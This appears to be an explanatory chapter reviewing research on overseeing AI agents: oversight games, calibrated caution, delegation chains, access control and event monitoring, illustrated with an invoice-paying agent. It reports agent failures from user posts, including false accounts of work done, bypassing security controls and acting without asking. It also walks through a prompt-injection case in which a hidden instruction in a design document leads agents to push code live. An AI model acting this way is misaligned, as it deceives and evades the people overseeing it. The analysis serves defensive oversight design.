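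In these examples, the human is better off when the agent asks less, so a firm that gives its reviewers better records and then receives fewer requests shouldn't conclude that its agent has become less cooperative. But this assumes that the agent and the firm share the same payoffs. If the invoice agent's goals differ from the firm's, its habit of acting without review is dangerous, and the firm can't tell from the number of requests whether the agent shares its goals.

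### The Oversight Game

Most of these models cover a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a long series of decisions. It adds a control layer to a trained agent whose behaviour is fixed. At each step, the agent proposes an action and the layer chooses to "play" (carry it out) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee" without knowing the layer's choice.

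| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | Proposed action goes ahead | Human's process keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

In the game, the human cannot override an agent that chooses to play rather than ask, even if she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to represent settings where forced intervention is too costly or impossible, and they say that safety then depends on the agent voluntarily submitting to oversight. In the invoice firm, the clerk could answer the agent's questions but could not hold a transfer.

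Their first theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, the long-run value $V$ to each side splits into a shared part and a remainder:

$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI}).$$

The policies $\pi_{AI}$ and $\pi_H$ are the rules the agent and the human use to choose in each situation. The potential $\Phi$ is the part of their value that both share. The rest of each side's value, $U$, depends only on the other side's policy, so when only the agent changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does.

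The theorem also makes an "ask-burden" assumption, which says that the human's remainder $U^H$ doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, she gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these two conditions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose.

The proof is short. If the agent gains 3 points by skipping a request, $\Phi$ rises by 3. The human's remainder doesn't fall, so she also gains at least 3. The conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, because they imply that she gains at least as much as the agent from every skipped request. An invoice agent with a hidden preference for one supplier could gain from a payment that hurts the firm, so the theorem wouldn't apply to that agent.

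A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with separate rewards in which oversight always means shutdown. That version assumes the human values the proposed action at least as much as the agent does, so it excludes the payments a firm would most want to review.

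The second theorem uses the shared reward and assumes that the agent and the human have at least one way of acting together that never leads to an unsafe action. If they use the safe combination with the lowest expected penalty for asking and overseeing, neither can reduce that penalty by changing its own behaviour alone without giving up safety. The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, and it treats safety as a fixed constraint. It also relies on someone having correctly specified which actions are unsafe in every situation.

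Overman and Bayati propose a large enough penalty for unsafe actions as an alternative to the constraint, but their proof has a gap that matters for long runs. It gives the penalty full weight at every step, although the reward discounts later steps. With their discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe action 300 steps into a run incurs only about a twentieth of the penalty, so a penalty that passes their test may be too small to deter it.

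They also relax the requirement that the human and the agent share a reward. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the agent gains by skipping a request, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One of their experiments uses $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the bound 200 points. An unsafe action in that experiment carries a penalty of only 50, so the bound guarantees little there.

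### Testing whether agents learn to ask

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient paths on a 10 × 12 grid, then placed lava at three points on those paths. The trained agent, which is kept fixed, walks through all three. The simulated human can recognise lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so it can intervene only by replacing the agent's proposed step with a random safe one. The penalty is 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

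The agent and the human learned separately by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates at which the agent asked and the human oversaw each fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%. In a second version, asking carried a penalty of 0.05 for the agent alone, and overseeing carried a penalty of 0.5 for the human alone. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, still without violations. A supervisor who knows less about the task than the agent can evidently keep the agent safe, as long as she recognises danger and the agent asks.

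The main experiment is closer to office work and uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services to carry out vague instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, converted each scenario into a small map of about ten states, with around two risky decisions. Acting without oversight at a risky decision usually causes harm and carries a penalty of 18 to 50 points. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3 points.

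In one scenario, a user wants everyone invited to a party to have access to a smart lock from 8 pm. The assistant must decide who counts as a guest and when access should end. Guessing carries an 80% risk of losing 40 points on the first decision and a 75% risk of losing another 40 on the second. Completing the task is worth 30 points, so never asking yields −32 on average. Overman and Bayati calculate about −18 for asking at every step and +21 for asking only at the two risky decisions. The +21 looks too high. Applying the same point deductions and early halts that they use for constant asking gives between 10.5 and 12.6, though asking selectively remains the best strategy.

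They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and the other as the "human", on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Averaged across ten training runs, the test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. At risky decisions, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the "human" oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%, although in one run the agent asked at 19.3% of safe steps.

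When training began, the models already asked and oversaw about 85% of the time at risky decisions and about 40 to 50% of the time at safe ones. They had been prompted to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky, so much of what they learned was to stop intervening needlessly. That is useful, since needless requests make constant approval impractical, but the experiment provides little evidence about real supervision. No person took part, and by design oversight at a risky decision always prevented the harm. The error rate $e$ was in effect zero, so the result does not account for the fatigue and mistakes of real reviewers.

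### Private information and credible requests

In the Oversight Game, neither side has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four choices, but only the human knows what she values and only the agent knows whether its proposal is sound. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor.

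A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. She would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. The harm happens even though both sides want the same outcome and one of them knows about the danger. Tong calls the range of cases like this a "slab" of avoidable harm.

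The harm is avoidable if the operator understands a request as a warning. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she knows to stop the grab whenever it asks. In this example, that convention gains an average of 96 points over never asking. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from outcomes and past requests, although a request affects her willingness to intervene only from the next round onwards.

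This is another reason for a firm not to have its agent ask about everything. If the invoice agent sends 1,000 requests a week, the clerk learns nothing about a particular payment from receiving a request. If the agent asks only when something in the contract looks wrong, the clerk has reason to look closely even when the invoice seems fine.

Tong's exact results for a single round assume that both sides share the same reward and that the agent can tell whether its proposal is harmful. The model also leaves out lasting physical effects, so an action in one round doesn't change the situation in the next. It therefore can't represent how Monday's change of bank details at the invoice firm affects Wednesday's payment. As in the Oversight Game, the human cannot override an agent that chooses to play.

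### Tuning caution to a risk level

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take the choice of whether to accept oversight away from the agent. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent scores several possible actions, one of which is a cautious baseline such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, also scores each action. The method then selects the action $a$ with the highest value of

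$$U(a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

$U$ is the agent's score, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, $a_0$ is the baseline and $\lambda_t$ is the current level of caution. The sum measures how much the overseers' ratings of an action differ from their ratings of the baseline. The overseers needn't agree on what the agent should do.

Suppose the invoice agent scores paying at 10 and holding at 0. The overseers' scores for paying and holding differ by a total of 2 for a routine invoice and 8 for an invoice with new bank details. At a caution level of 2, the routine payment scores 6 (10 − 2 × 2), so it goes out. The payment to the new bank details scores −6 (10 − 2 × 8), so the system holds it.

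After each decision, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

$\alpha$ is the loss rate the firm is willing to accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a wrong payment raises caution by 0.49 and a decision without loss lowers it by 0.01, so it takes 49 decisions without loss to undo the effect of one wrong payment.

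Adding up the adjustments shows that the average loss over $T$ decisions is exactly $\alpha + (\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. If caution can't grow without limit, any excess over $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so the long-run average loss is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

The guarantee is weaker over short periods. If caution starts at 0 and losses stop whenever it reaches 5, caution can never exceed 5.49. Over the first week's 200 payments, the average loss could then be as high as 7.5%, or 14 wrong payments, against a target of 2%. After 1,000 payments, the limit falls to 3.1%.

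Overman and Bayati's method requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that enough caution, kept up for long enough, brings the loss rate down to an acceptable level. The baseline must therefore be safe, and holding payments may not be if the firm could incur penalties for it. At least one overseer must also score a fraudulent payment differently from holding it. Otherwise, the method's penalty is zero and no level of caution will stop the payment. The harness must run only the action that the method selects.

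The researchers tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately adversarial agent. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games used to measure unethical behaviour, where it substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both tests.

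A target rate is an average over decisions, so it still permits individual violations. A transfer of €480,000 for a bill of €4,800 can count as a loss of at most 1, and the system can make one such mistake and still meet a 2% target. The system must also observe losses soon enough to respond. If the firm takes a month to discover that a bank account is fraudulent, the method will have recorded each payment into it as a success and lowered its caution every time.

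## Delegating limited authority to agents and their sub-agents

Before an agent starts, the firm decides which accounts, sums and suppliers the agent may deal with and how much of that authority it may pass on to a sub-agent. This is a larger decision than approving a request, which settles only one action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines good delegation as a series of decisions that allocate a task and transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. These decisions set roles and boundaries, make the intent clear and give the parties grounds to trust each other. The paper, by three Google DeepMind researchers, is a design proposal without experiments or proofs.

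By this definition, a firm that gives the invoice agent a bank login and a folder of invoices has only partly delegated the task. It has assigned the work and handed over authority, but it has not specified who answers for a wrong payment or what the agent should do with an invoice that its instructions don't cover.

### How much to hand over

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that affect delegation, including its complexity, its duration and the harm a failure would do. Two matter most for limiting authority. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the result, and how much time or money that takes. A mathematical proof or code with good tests is easy to check, so the delegator needs little trust in whoever produced it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or a lot of human labour to check the work. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects.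 An agent can undo changes to a draft email, but it can't take the email back after sending it.

The invoice agent's tasks differ in how easy they are to check and to undo. Matching an invoice to a purchase order is easy to check and redo, so the firm can delegate it almost entirely. A transfer is easy to check against the ledger but hard to reverse, so a spending limit makes sense. Changing a supplier's bank details is the worst case, because checking the new details means phoning the supplier, and a mistake may cost the full amount of the next invoice. A firm could easily misclassify this change as low risk, because it is easy to undo until the agent pays into the new account.

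When a result is too hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to keep splitting the task until someone can check each piece, which they call "contract-first decomposition". This works well for catching errors within a piece, but it doesn't catch pieces that are each acceptable but add up to something the firm would refuse, such as one large invoice paid in five instalments. They also accept that delegators can skip the procedure for short, routine, low-stakes tasks, which don't justify the overhead.

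Reversibility also determines what happens after a failure. If the failed work is reversible, the delegator can reassign it automatically. If it is irreversible and the stakes are high, the system must stop at once or escalate to a person. For example, if a sub-agent books a Portuguese invoice to the wrong cost centre, the invoice agent can give the entry to another sub-agent. If money has gone to the wrong account, the run halts or the accounts manager gets a call. This rule applies only after someone notices the failure, so it prevents a second bad transfer but not the first. To prevent the first, the framework separately requires agents to obtain explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action.

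### Monitoring down a chain

The delegator and the agent should also agree on monitoring before the work begins. Tomašev and colleagues break this into five choices, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option | In the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the final result | Follow intermediate steps, resources and methods | Reconcile the ledger on Friday, or follow each lookup and entry |
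| Observability | Infer progress from side effects | Ask for status or receive a live stream of events | Read the bank statement, or subscribe to the agent's events |
| Transparency | See only inputs and outputs | Inspect reasoning, decision logic and memory | See which invoices went in and which payments came out, or read why |
| Privacy | The agent reveals all its data | The agent proves a computation correct without revealing the data | Open the supplier contracts to the monitor, or keep them closed |
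| Topology | Watch only the agent directly below | Rely on signed reports about agents further down | Watch the invoice agent, or also receive its reports on sub-agents |

They consider step-by-step monitoring essential for long or critical tasks, but they warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what goes on inside it, so access to the reasoning helps less than it seems to. The privacy option uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party show that a computation on hidden data was correct. Such a proof could show that the agent added up the invoices properly, but not that the invoices were genuine.

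The last row matters most for sub-agents. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C. A may have no contract with C and no access to its records, and B may not want to reveal C's identity. Under the proposal, B monitors C and writes a short report, for example that C completed the sub-task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of computing time. B signs the report cryptographically and sends it to A with its own status update. A then checks B's work and verifies that B properly checked C's. Responsibility follows the same path, so if C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable and B holds C liable.

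A signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but B can still sign a false or careless report. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a trusted third party to certify B's monitoring. Even then, the invoice agent and its sub-agent probably run on the same underlying model, so the invoice agent may misread the foreign-language batch in the same way when it checks the sub-agent's work. A firm whose own harness runs both agents should record the sub-agent's actions directly and treat the signed report as a convenience. The report is much more useful when the sub-agent belongs to another company and the firm can't see its records.

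### Requests that no rule forbids

Signed reports show what each agent did with a request, but not whether it should have accepted the request. In research on human organisations, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents, whose zone depends on their safety training and system instructions. An agent complies with any request that doesn't trigger a clear violation.

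In a chain of agents, this lets an unsuitable request pass all the way down. Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and the agent tells its sub-agent to pay every outstanding foreign-language invoice. One is from a supplier whose deliveries are in dispute, which the director knows and the sub-agent doesn't. No rule forbids clearing a backlog, dividing up a batch or paying a valid invoice, so the firm makes a payment it meant to withhold. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents in such chains as "unthinking" routers. A more cautious sub-agent might still say nothing, because models tend to defer to whoever instructs them, whether a person or another agent.

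Their remedy, "dynamic cognitive friction", is for an agent to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context that it should challenge the delegator or ask a person. Deciding when to ask is again difficult, and it is harder here because the sub-agent lacks the fact that would make it suspicious. It would help more if the invoice agent sent the reason for the task and the known exceptions along with the batch, which is the "clarity of intent" in the definition.

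A cruder device for long chains is the "liability firebreak". At a point fixed in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for renewed authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. The firm could place a firebreak wherever a sub-agent is about to start its own sub-agents, so that the director learns of the third level before it is created.

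### One permission, from the firm to the sub-agent

A request can be unsuitable without breaking a rule, but many unsuitable actions are impossible if the agent lacks the permission for them. Tomašev and colleagues require "privilege attenuation", which means that an agent never passes on its full authority. It grants the sub-agent only the part that the sub-task needs. They also want limits on operations as well as on tools, so that an agent might read certain rows of a database without being able to change them. For the foreign-language batch, the two grants could look like this:

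| Term | Firm to invoice agent | Invoice agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Suppliers already in the ledger | 15 invoices in this batch |
| Spending | €10,000 per transfer, €300,000 for the week | €5,000 per transfer, €40,000 in total |
| Condition | Invoice matches a purchase order | The same |
| Expiry | Friday evening | Tuesday evening |
| Further delegation | One level | None |
| Provenance | Finance director | Invoice agent, under the director's grant |

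Every term in the right-hand column is at least as strict as the one beside it, but that isn't enough to limit total spending. If the invoice agent started ten sub-agents and gave each the same €300,000 limit it has, no sub-agent's limit would exceed the invoice agent's, but together they could spend €3 million. When several agents share a budget, the bank or the harness has to keep a single count of spending across the whole chain.

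Most online services handle delegation with OAuth, a standard under which a user approves a token, a kind of digital pass that lets an application act on the user's account. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that tokens suit chains of agents badly, because their contents stay fixed once issued and each further hop needs another token nested inside the last. The two researchers, who work at a Huawei research centre in Germany, propose to keep the current delegations in a graph that a program consults at every request. The graph records who delegated to whom and on what conditions, which agents have an active session, and which area of the business each session and each resource belongs to. For a given resource and a given permission, the rule is

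$$\text{allowed} = \text{people} \cup (\text{agents in scope} \cap \text{agents delegated by those people}).$$

The "people" are those who already had the permission under the firm's existing rules, which don't change. When the sub-agent asks to pay the seventh invoice in its batch, the program checks that the director herself may pay from that account. It then checks that an unbroken chain of delegation leads from her through the invoice agent to the sub-agent, with every condition still in force, and that the sub-agent has an active session in the right area. If any check fails, the program refuses. Ibrahim and Li prove that all three hold whenever their system grants an agent access, so every agent's permission traces back to a person who already had it.

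Revocation follows from the same result. If the director deletes her delegation to the invoice agent, the chain breaks, and both that agent and its sub-agent fail the next check. Nobody has to find or notify the sub-agent, which partly makes up for the difficulty formal models of corrigibility have with sub-agents that don't receive the stop command. Revocation doesn't reverse transfers that have already left the bank. And if the accounts manager, who may also make payments, has separately delegated to the sub-agent, a second valid chain remains and the sub-agent can carry on. A director who wants to be sure can ask the system which agents still have access.

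The proof doesn't guarantee that authority narrows with each delegation. It requires a person with the permission, a chain and a session, but it doesn't require the sub-agent's authority to be compared with that of the agent that appointed it. In the core design as published, a delegation covers every permission the person holds on a resource. A sub-agent that the invoice agent appointed only to read invoices could therefore also edit them if the director can, unless a condition on the delegation rules this out. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that each field has to work out for itself which scopes are narrower than others. This is easy for sums and dates but much harder for purposes, since it's unclear whether "resolve supplier queries" is narrower than "manage supplier accounts" or merely different.

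The checks are fast enough for practical use. Ibrahim and Li tested them on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as it had without agents, because a minority of checks were slow. The delay would be negligible for an agent that takes seconds to choose each step.

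### When the agent's goal changes

The reason for granting a permission can lapse even when the permission is narrow, traceable and unexpired. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has access to a database when its objective changes from analysing data to configuring the system. Ordinary access control assigns permissions by role, usually at the start of a session, so it does not check whether the agent should still have access.

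MI9 uses continuous authorization, which re-examines permissions during the run. One component tracks the agent's current goal, risk and history, using MI9's record of events. A second tracks which permissions each sub-agent has inherited, and a third applies the firm's policies to both. If the agent's goal changes or its risk rises, the system re-evaluates and can change or withdraw a permission while the agent is working. If a new goal would move the agent into a higher risk tier, the system refuses by default.

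Suppose the invoice agent finds several misspelt supplier names and decides to tidy up the supplier records. It already has permission to edit the ledger because it needs to enter payments. With fixed permissions, it could start rewriting addresses and bank details at once. With continuous authorization, the system suspends the agent's edit access when its goal changes, until someone decides whether the permission the firm granted for entering payments should extend to supplier records.

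The system also checks delegations against a table of who may pass on which permissions, records where each one came from and gives it an expiry date. Any required approval must come before the permission is used. If the system restricts the invoice agent's tools, it can also restrict that agent's sub-agents, so that the agent can't use them to do the same work. If a sub-agent commits a violation, the system can more closely monitor the agent that started that sub-agent.

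All of this depends on detecting that the goal has changed. Some agent software reports only actions, and an agent can drift into new work without stating a new goal. In either case, the system has to infer the change from the agent's behaviour, which is slower and less certain. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 only on simulated records, and their main results cover the whole framework, so they don't show how well this component detects a change of goal.

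### Letting a record widen autonomy

A firm will also want to expand the authority of an agent that does well. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent with little standing faces transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation works with minimal intervention. They note that an agent can inflate its reputation by taking only easy tasks. A less obvious problem arises when a reviewer has been correcting the agent's work all along.

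Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates raw competence $\sigma_{\text{raw}}$, the share of results that are right before review, from delivered quality $\sigma_{\text{corr}}$, the share that are right afterwards. If the reviewer catches and fixes a fraction $c$ of the errors,

$$\sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma_{\text{raw}} + (1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c.$$

If the invoice agent gets 70% of payments right and a clerk fixes 90% of its errors, the firm sees 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 97% correct payments. Removing the clerk would lower that to 70%, and a week of 200 payments would contain about 60 mistakes instead of six. But an accounts manager who looks at the 97% figure might well conclude that the agent no longer needs the clerk.

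Azevedo, an independent researcher, calls this masking. It hides deterioration as well as weakness. If the agent's competence falls from 70% to 60%, delivered quality falls only from 97% to 96%, which few people would notice in a week's figures. Improvement is nearly as hard to see, since a rise in competence from 70% to 90% raises delivered quality only from 97% to 99%. The better the reviewer, the less the delivered figure reflects the agent's competence. Azevedo therefore argues that authority should depend on the raw record alone.

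The same model gives the amount of review that a target requires. To deliver quality $p$, the reviewer must check at least this share of the work:

$$\frac{p-\sigma_{\text{raw}}}{(1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c}.$$

To reach a target of 95%, an agent with 70% competence needs review on 93% of its payments, or 186 out of 200. If its competence rises to 90%, reviewing 112 is enough. This is a sensible way to give an agent more autonomy as its record improves, because the firm can calculate how far to relax review while still meeting the target. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in the payments the clerk checks and the ones she skips. A clerk who can pick out the risky payments could meet the target with fewer checks.

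Saving each payment as the agent proposed it and counting the clerk's corrections gives an estimate of the agent's raw competence, but a careless clerk makes the agent look better in this record too. If the agent gets 30% of payments wrong and the clerk catches 90% of the errors, she corrects 27% of payments, which suggests a competence of 73%, close to the true 70%. If she catches only half, she corrects 15%, and the agent appears to be 85% competent. To avoid this bias, someone has to check a random sample of the agent's proposals thoroughly and independently of the normal review.

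Old evidence should also lose weight, because suppliers and models change. In Azevedo's model, the competence score settles at

$$\sigma^*_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\eta\,\sigma_{\text{skill}} + \delta\,\sigma_0}{\eta+\delta},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{skill}}$ is the agent's true competence, $\eta$ the rate of new observations, $\delta$ the rate at which old ones lose relevance, and $\sigma_0$ the score of an agent without a record. With $\eta = 10$, $\delta = 2$ and a true competence of 80%, the score settles at about 67% if an unknown agent starts at zero, and at 75% if it starts at one half. A cautious firm would choose the lower starting point and accept that it will somewhat underrate good agents.

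The theory's method for setting the best level of delegation is less convincing. Azevedo proposes a ceiling on autonomy that never falls as competence rises, which makes sense. Beneath that ceiling, however, the agent's optimal share of work is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is its raw competence. This peaks at 75% and then falls, so an agent that gets 99% right would receive less than a third of the share of one that gets 75% right. Azevedo's explanation is that review rarely finds errors in very reliable work, but that is a reason to review such work less rather than to give the agent less of it.

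Masking follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on this formula. In Azevedo's simulations, policies that relied on the delivered figure gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulator used the same assumptions as the theory, including that the reviewer's catch rate never changes and that agents don't adapt to being reviewed, so the 36% is an illustration and not a forecast for real firms.

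A track record is also useful only if it can be tied to the agent that earned it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an operator who builds a good reputation under one identity and then secretly swaps the underlying model. They propose tying an agent's identity to its observed behaviour and a fingerprint of its model, as well as to a cryptographic key and a responsible person. The invoice firm could face the same problem without any bad intent. If the vendor updates the model, the agent keeps its name and login, but its months of accurate payments are evidence about the old model. The firm should then return to closer review until the new model has its own record.

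### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft studied how delegation goes wrong in practice. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a failure when an agent carried out delegated work in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded general complaints and cases where the agent simply lacked the ability. Using a language model to sort the posts, they found 4,367 that described at least one failure, and 6,623 failures in total. The resulting classification, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

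The largest group, at 29.0% of instances, covers agents that run on without progress, waste resources or stop too early. Failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan make up 26.8%, and false accounts of what the agent did or could do make up 17.3%. Failures involving the limits of an agent's authority come fourth, at 15.7%. Within this group, agents worked outside their task in 7.5% of all instances, took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%, bypassed a security control in 1.3%, and started unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much power in 0.6%. The remaining groups are poor social conduct such as flattery (6.8%), exposure of private information (2.5%) and passing a check without meeting its purpose (1.9%).

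These figures are shares of complaints and don't measure how often failures occur. People post about what annoys them, and most of the posts came from communities for programmers or people who run their own models. In a check against 95 hand-labelled posts, about 95% of the failures the sorting model flagged were correct, but it found only about two thirds of all the failures. The collection therefore probably contains more than 6,623 reports.

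Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026, almost half of them software engineers. They first asked participants to describe a failure from memory. Only 36 described a specific one, and together the answers covered just 14 categories. Each participant also read scenarios for five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. For every category, at least some participants recognised the failure from the scenarios. A firm that asks its staff whether an agent has been causing trouble will therefore probably hear about only some of the failures.

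Users rated the failures they considered more serious as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. They rated several failures of authority as both serious and hard to notice, including acting without asking and giving sub-agents too much power. Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5, compared with 1.93 for asking too often. Of the 17 people who rated bypassing security controls, 5 said they had experienced it. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, many of whom were judging something they had only imagined, so the exact order of the categories is unreliable. The participants also judged needless questions from a single scenario, which can't reproduce the effect of a thousand requests a week.

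Respondents most often proposed rewriting the agent's instructions (36% of responses). When an agent had overstepped its authority, they tended to suggest tighter permissions. But respondents who had experienced a failure leaned towards new instructions and manual checks, while those who had only imagined one were more willing to change permissions. Those with experience may have preferred instructions because they are quicker to change. Instructions are also the weaker remedy because they depend on the agent's compliance, and in 13% of the Reddit instances the agent ignored an explicit instruction.

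### Misuse of authority the agent properly holds

Tighter permissions would address most of the 15.7%, but would do little about an agent that loops all night, departs from the agreed plan or reports a payment it never made, because the agent does these things with access it is supposed to have.

An outsider can also misuse an agent's legitimate access by tricking the agent into acting on their behalf. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy". Tomašev and colleagues propose granting sensitive access only when a task needs it, only for as long as the task lasts and, where appropriate, with human approval. This shortens the time in which the trick can work, but during that time the agent's credentials are valid and its requests still pass the access check.

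Ibrahim and Li's example of a team of coding agents shows both the value and the limit of access control. Alice, a developer, delegates to a planning agent, which appoints one sub-agent to read documents and another to change code. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to the live system. The reading agent may follow the instruction, but it has no authority over the code, so the attempt fails. Ibrahim and Li conclude that reading a malicious document can't by itself cause a push unless the coding agent has independently received access. In a working software team, however, the coding agent normally has that access. If the reading agent's summary presents the instruction as part of the design, the planning agent may pass it on as an ordinary task, and the coding agent will carry it out with a valid chain of delegation back to Alice.

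People can also exploit the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone with a harmful aim can divide the work into harmless-looking tasks for different agents, and that the harm may appear only when the results are combined. No agent exceeds its permissions or has enough information to object.

Permission limits still cap the damage. The invoice agent can't lose more than €300,000 in a week, and the finance director can lower that limit to a loss she could bear. But a bad payment passes the same limits as a good one of the same size. For example, the sub-agent could spend €40,000 on 15 invoices that have matching purchase orders but are for goods that never arrived. The bank would pay, because the sub-agent's scope, expiry date and chain of authority are all in order.

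## Recording behaviour and checking it against rules

An agent can pay for goods that never arrived without exceeding its permissions, but its other actions that week can make the payment look wrong. For example, it may never have looked up a delivery note. To notice this, the firm needs a record of what the agent did and a way to check that record against rules. Wang and colleagues designed MI9, a framework that provides both. It scores how closely to watch an agent, records the agent's behaviour as a stream of events, checks the stream against rules and measures whether the behaviour is changing.

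### How closely to watch an agent

MI9 starts with an Agency-Risk Index, which determines how many of its checks apply to an agent and how often they run. The index covers autonomy (carrying out multi-step tasks alone), adaptability (changing behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (keeping information between sessions). Each dimension has four criteria scored from 0 to 3, so its maximum is 12.

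The invoice agent might score 8 for autonomy: 2 for plans with branches, 1 for goals it can adjust only within limits, 3 for handing work to sub-agents and 2 for deciding alone within set parameters. If it scores 5 for adaptability and 6 for continuity, its index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{8}{12}+\frac{5}{12}+\frac{6}{12}\right) = \frac{19}{36} \approx 0.53.$$

The boundaries between the four tiers are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the agent falls into the third tier, for "highly capable" agents. Two reasonable people could easily differ by a point on a criterion, and one point less on any of them would give the agent a score of exactly 0.50 and move it to the second tier, where monitoring is lighter.

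The index also leaves out the sums at stake. Its twelve criteria measure what an agent can do, so an agent with a €10,000 limit and one with the master login to the bank could get the same score. Wang and colleagues bring in financial exposure only later, in an example of how a firm might choose its response to a violation.

They weight the three dimensions equally because they think each calls for a different kind of oversight. But an average doesn't show which dimension is high. An agent that scores 12, 0 and 0 makes every decision itself and remembers nothing, while one that scores 4, 4 and 4 is modest in every respect, yet both get 0.33. A firm would do better to use the three scores separately, for example by letting autonomy alone determine which actions need approval.

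### What goes into the record

MI9 sorts events into three kinds:

| Kind of event | What it covers | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Plans, goals, use of memory | Sets itself the goal of tidying up supplier records |
| Action | Tool calls, calls to outside services, requests for access | Edits the ledger or makes a transfer |
| Coordination | Messages between agents, new sub-agents, handovers to people | Starts a sub-agent for the foreign-language batch |

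Each event also includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policies that apply. An adapter converts reports from the firm's software into this format, so the record can contain only what that software exposes.

Suppose the software vendor lets the firm record only the agent's actions, and the invoice agent pays a fraudster. The record shows that the agent opened a message on Monday, edited a supplier's bank details and made the transfer on Wednesday. It doesn't show whether the agent made the edit because of a request in the message or because the agent had decided to tidy up the records. The firm also can't enforce a rule such as "no changes to bank details while the goal is to pay invoices", because the record doesn't include the agent's goals.

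Many firms will be in this position. Wang and colleagues write that agent software that reports each step as it happens, such as LangChain, supports comprehensive monitoring, but their table of integrations lists only "limited cognitive events" for LangChain. Cognitive events, such as an agent declaring its goal, are also weaker evidence than actions. The bank can confirm that a transfer took place, but not that the agent was pursuing the goal it declared, because nobody outside the agent can check that.

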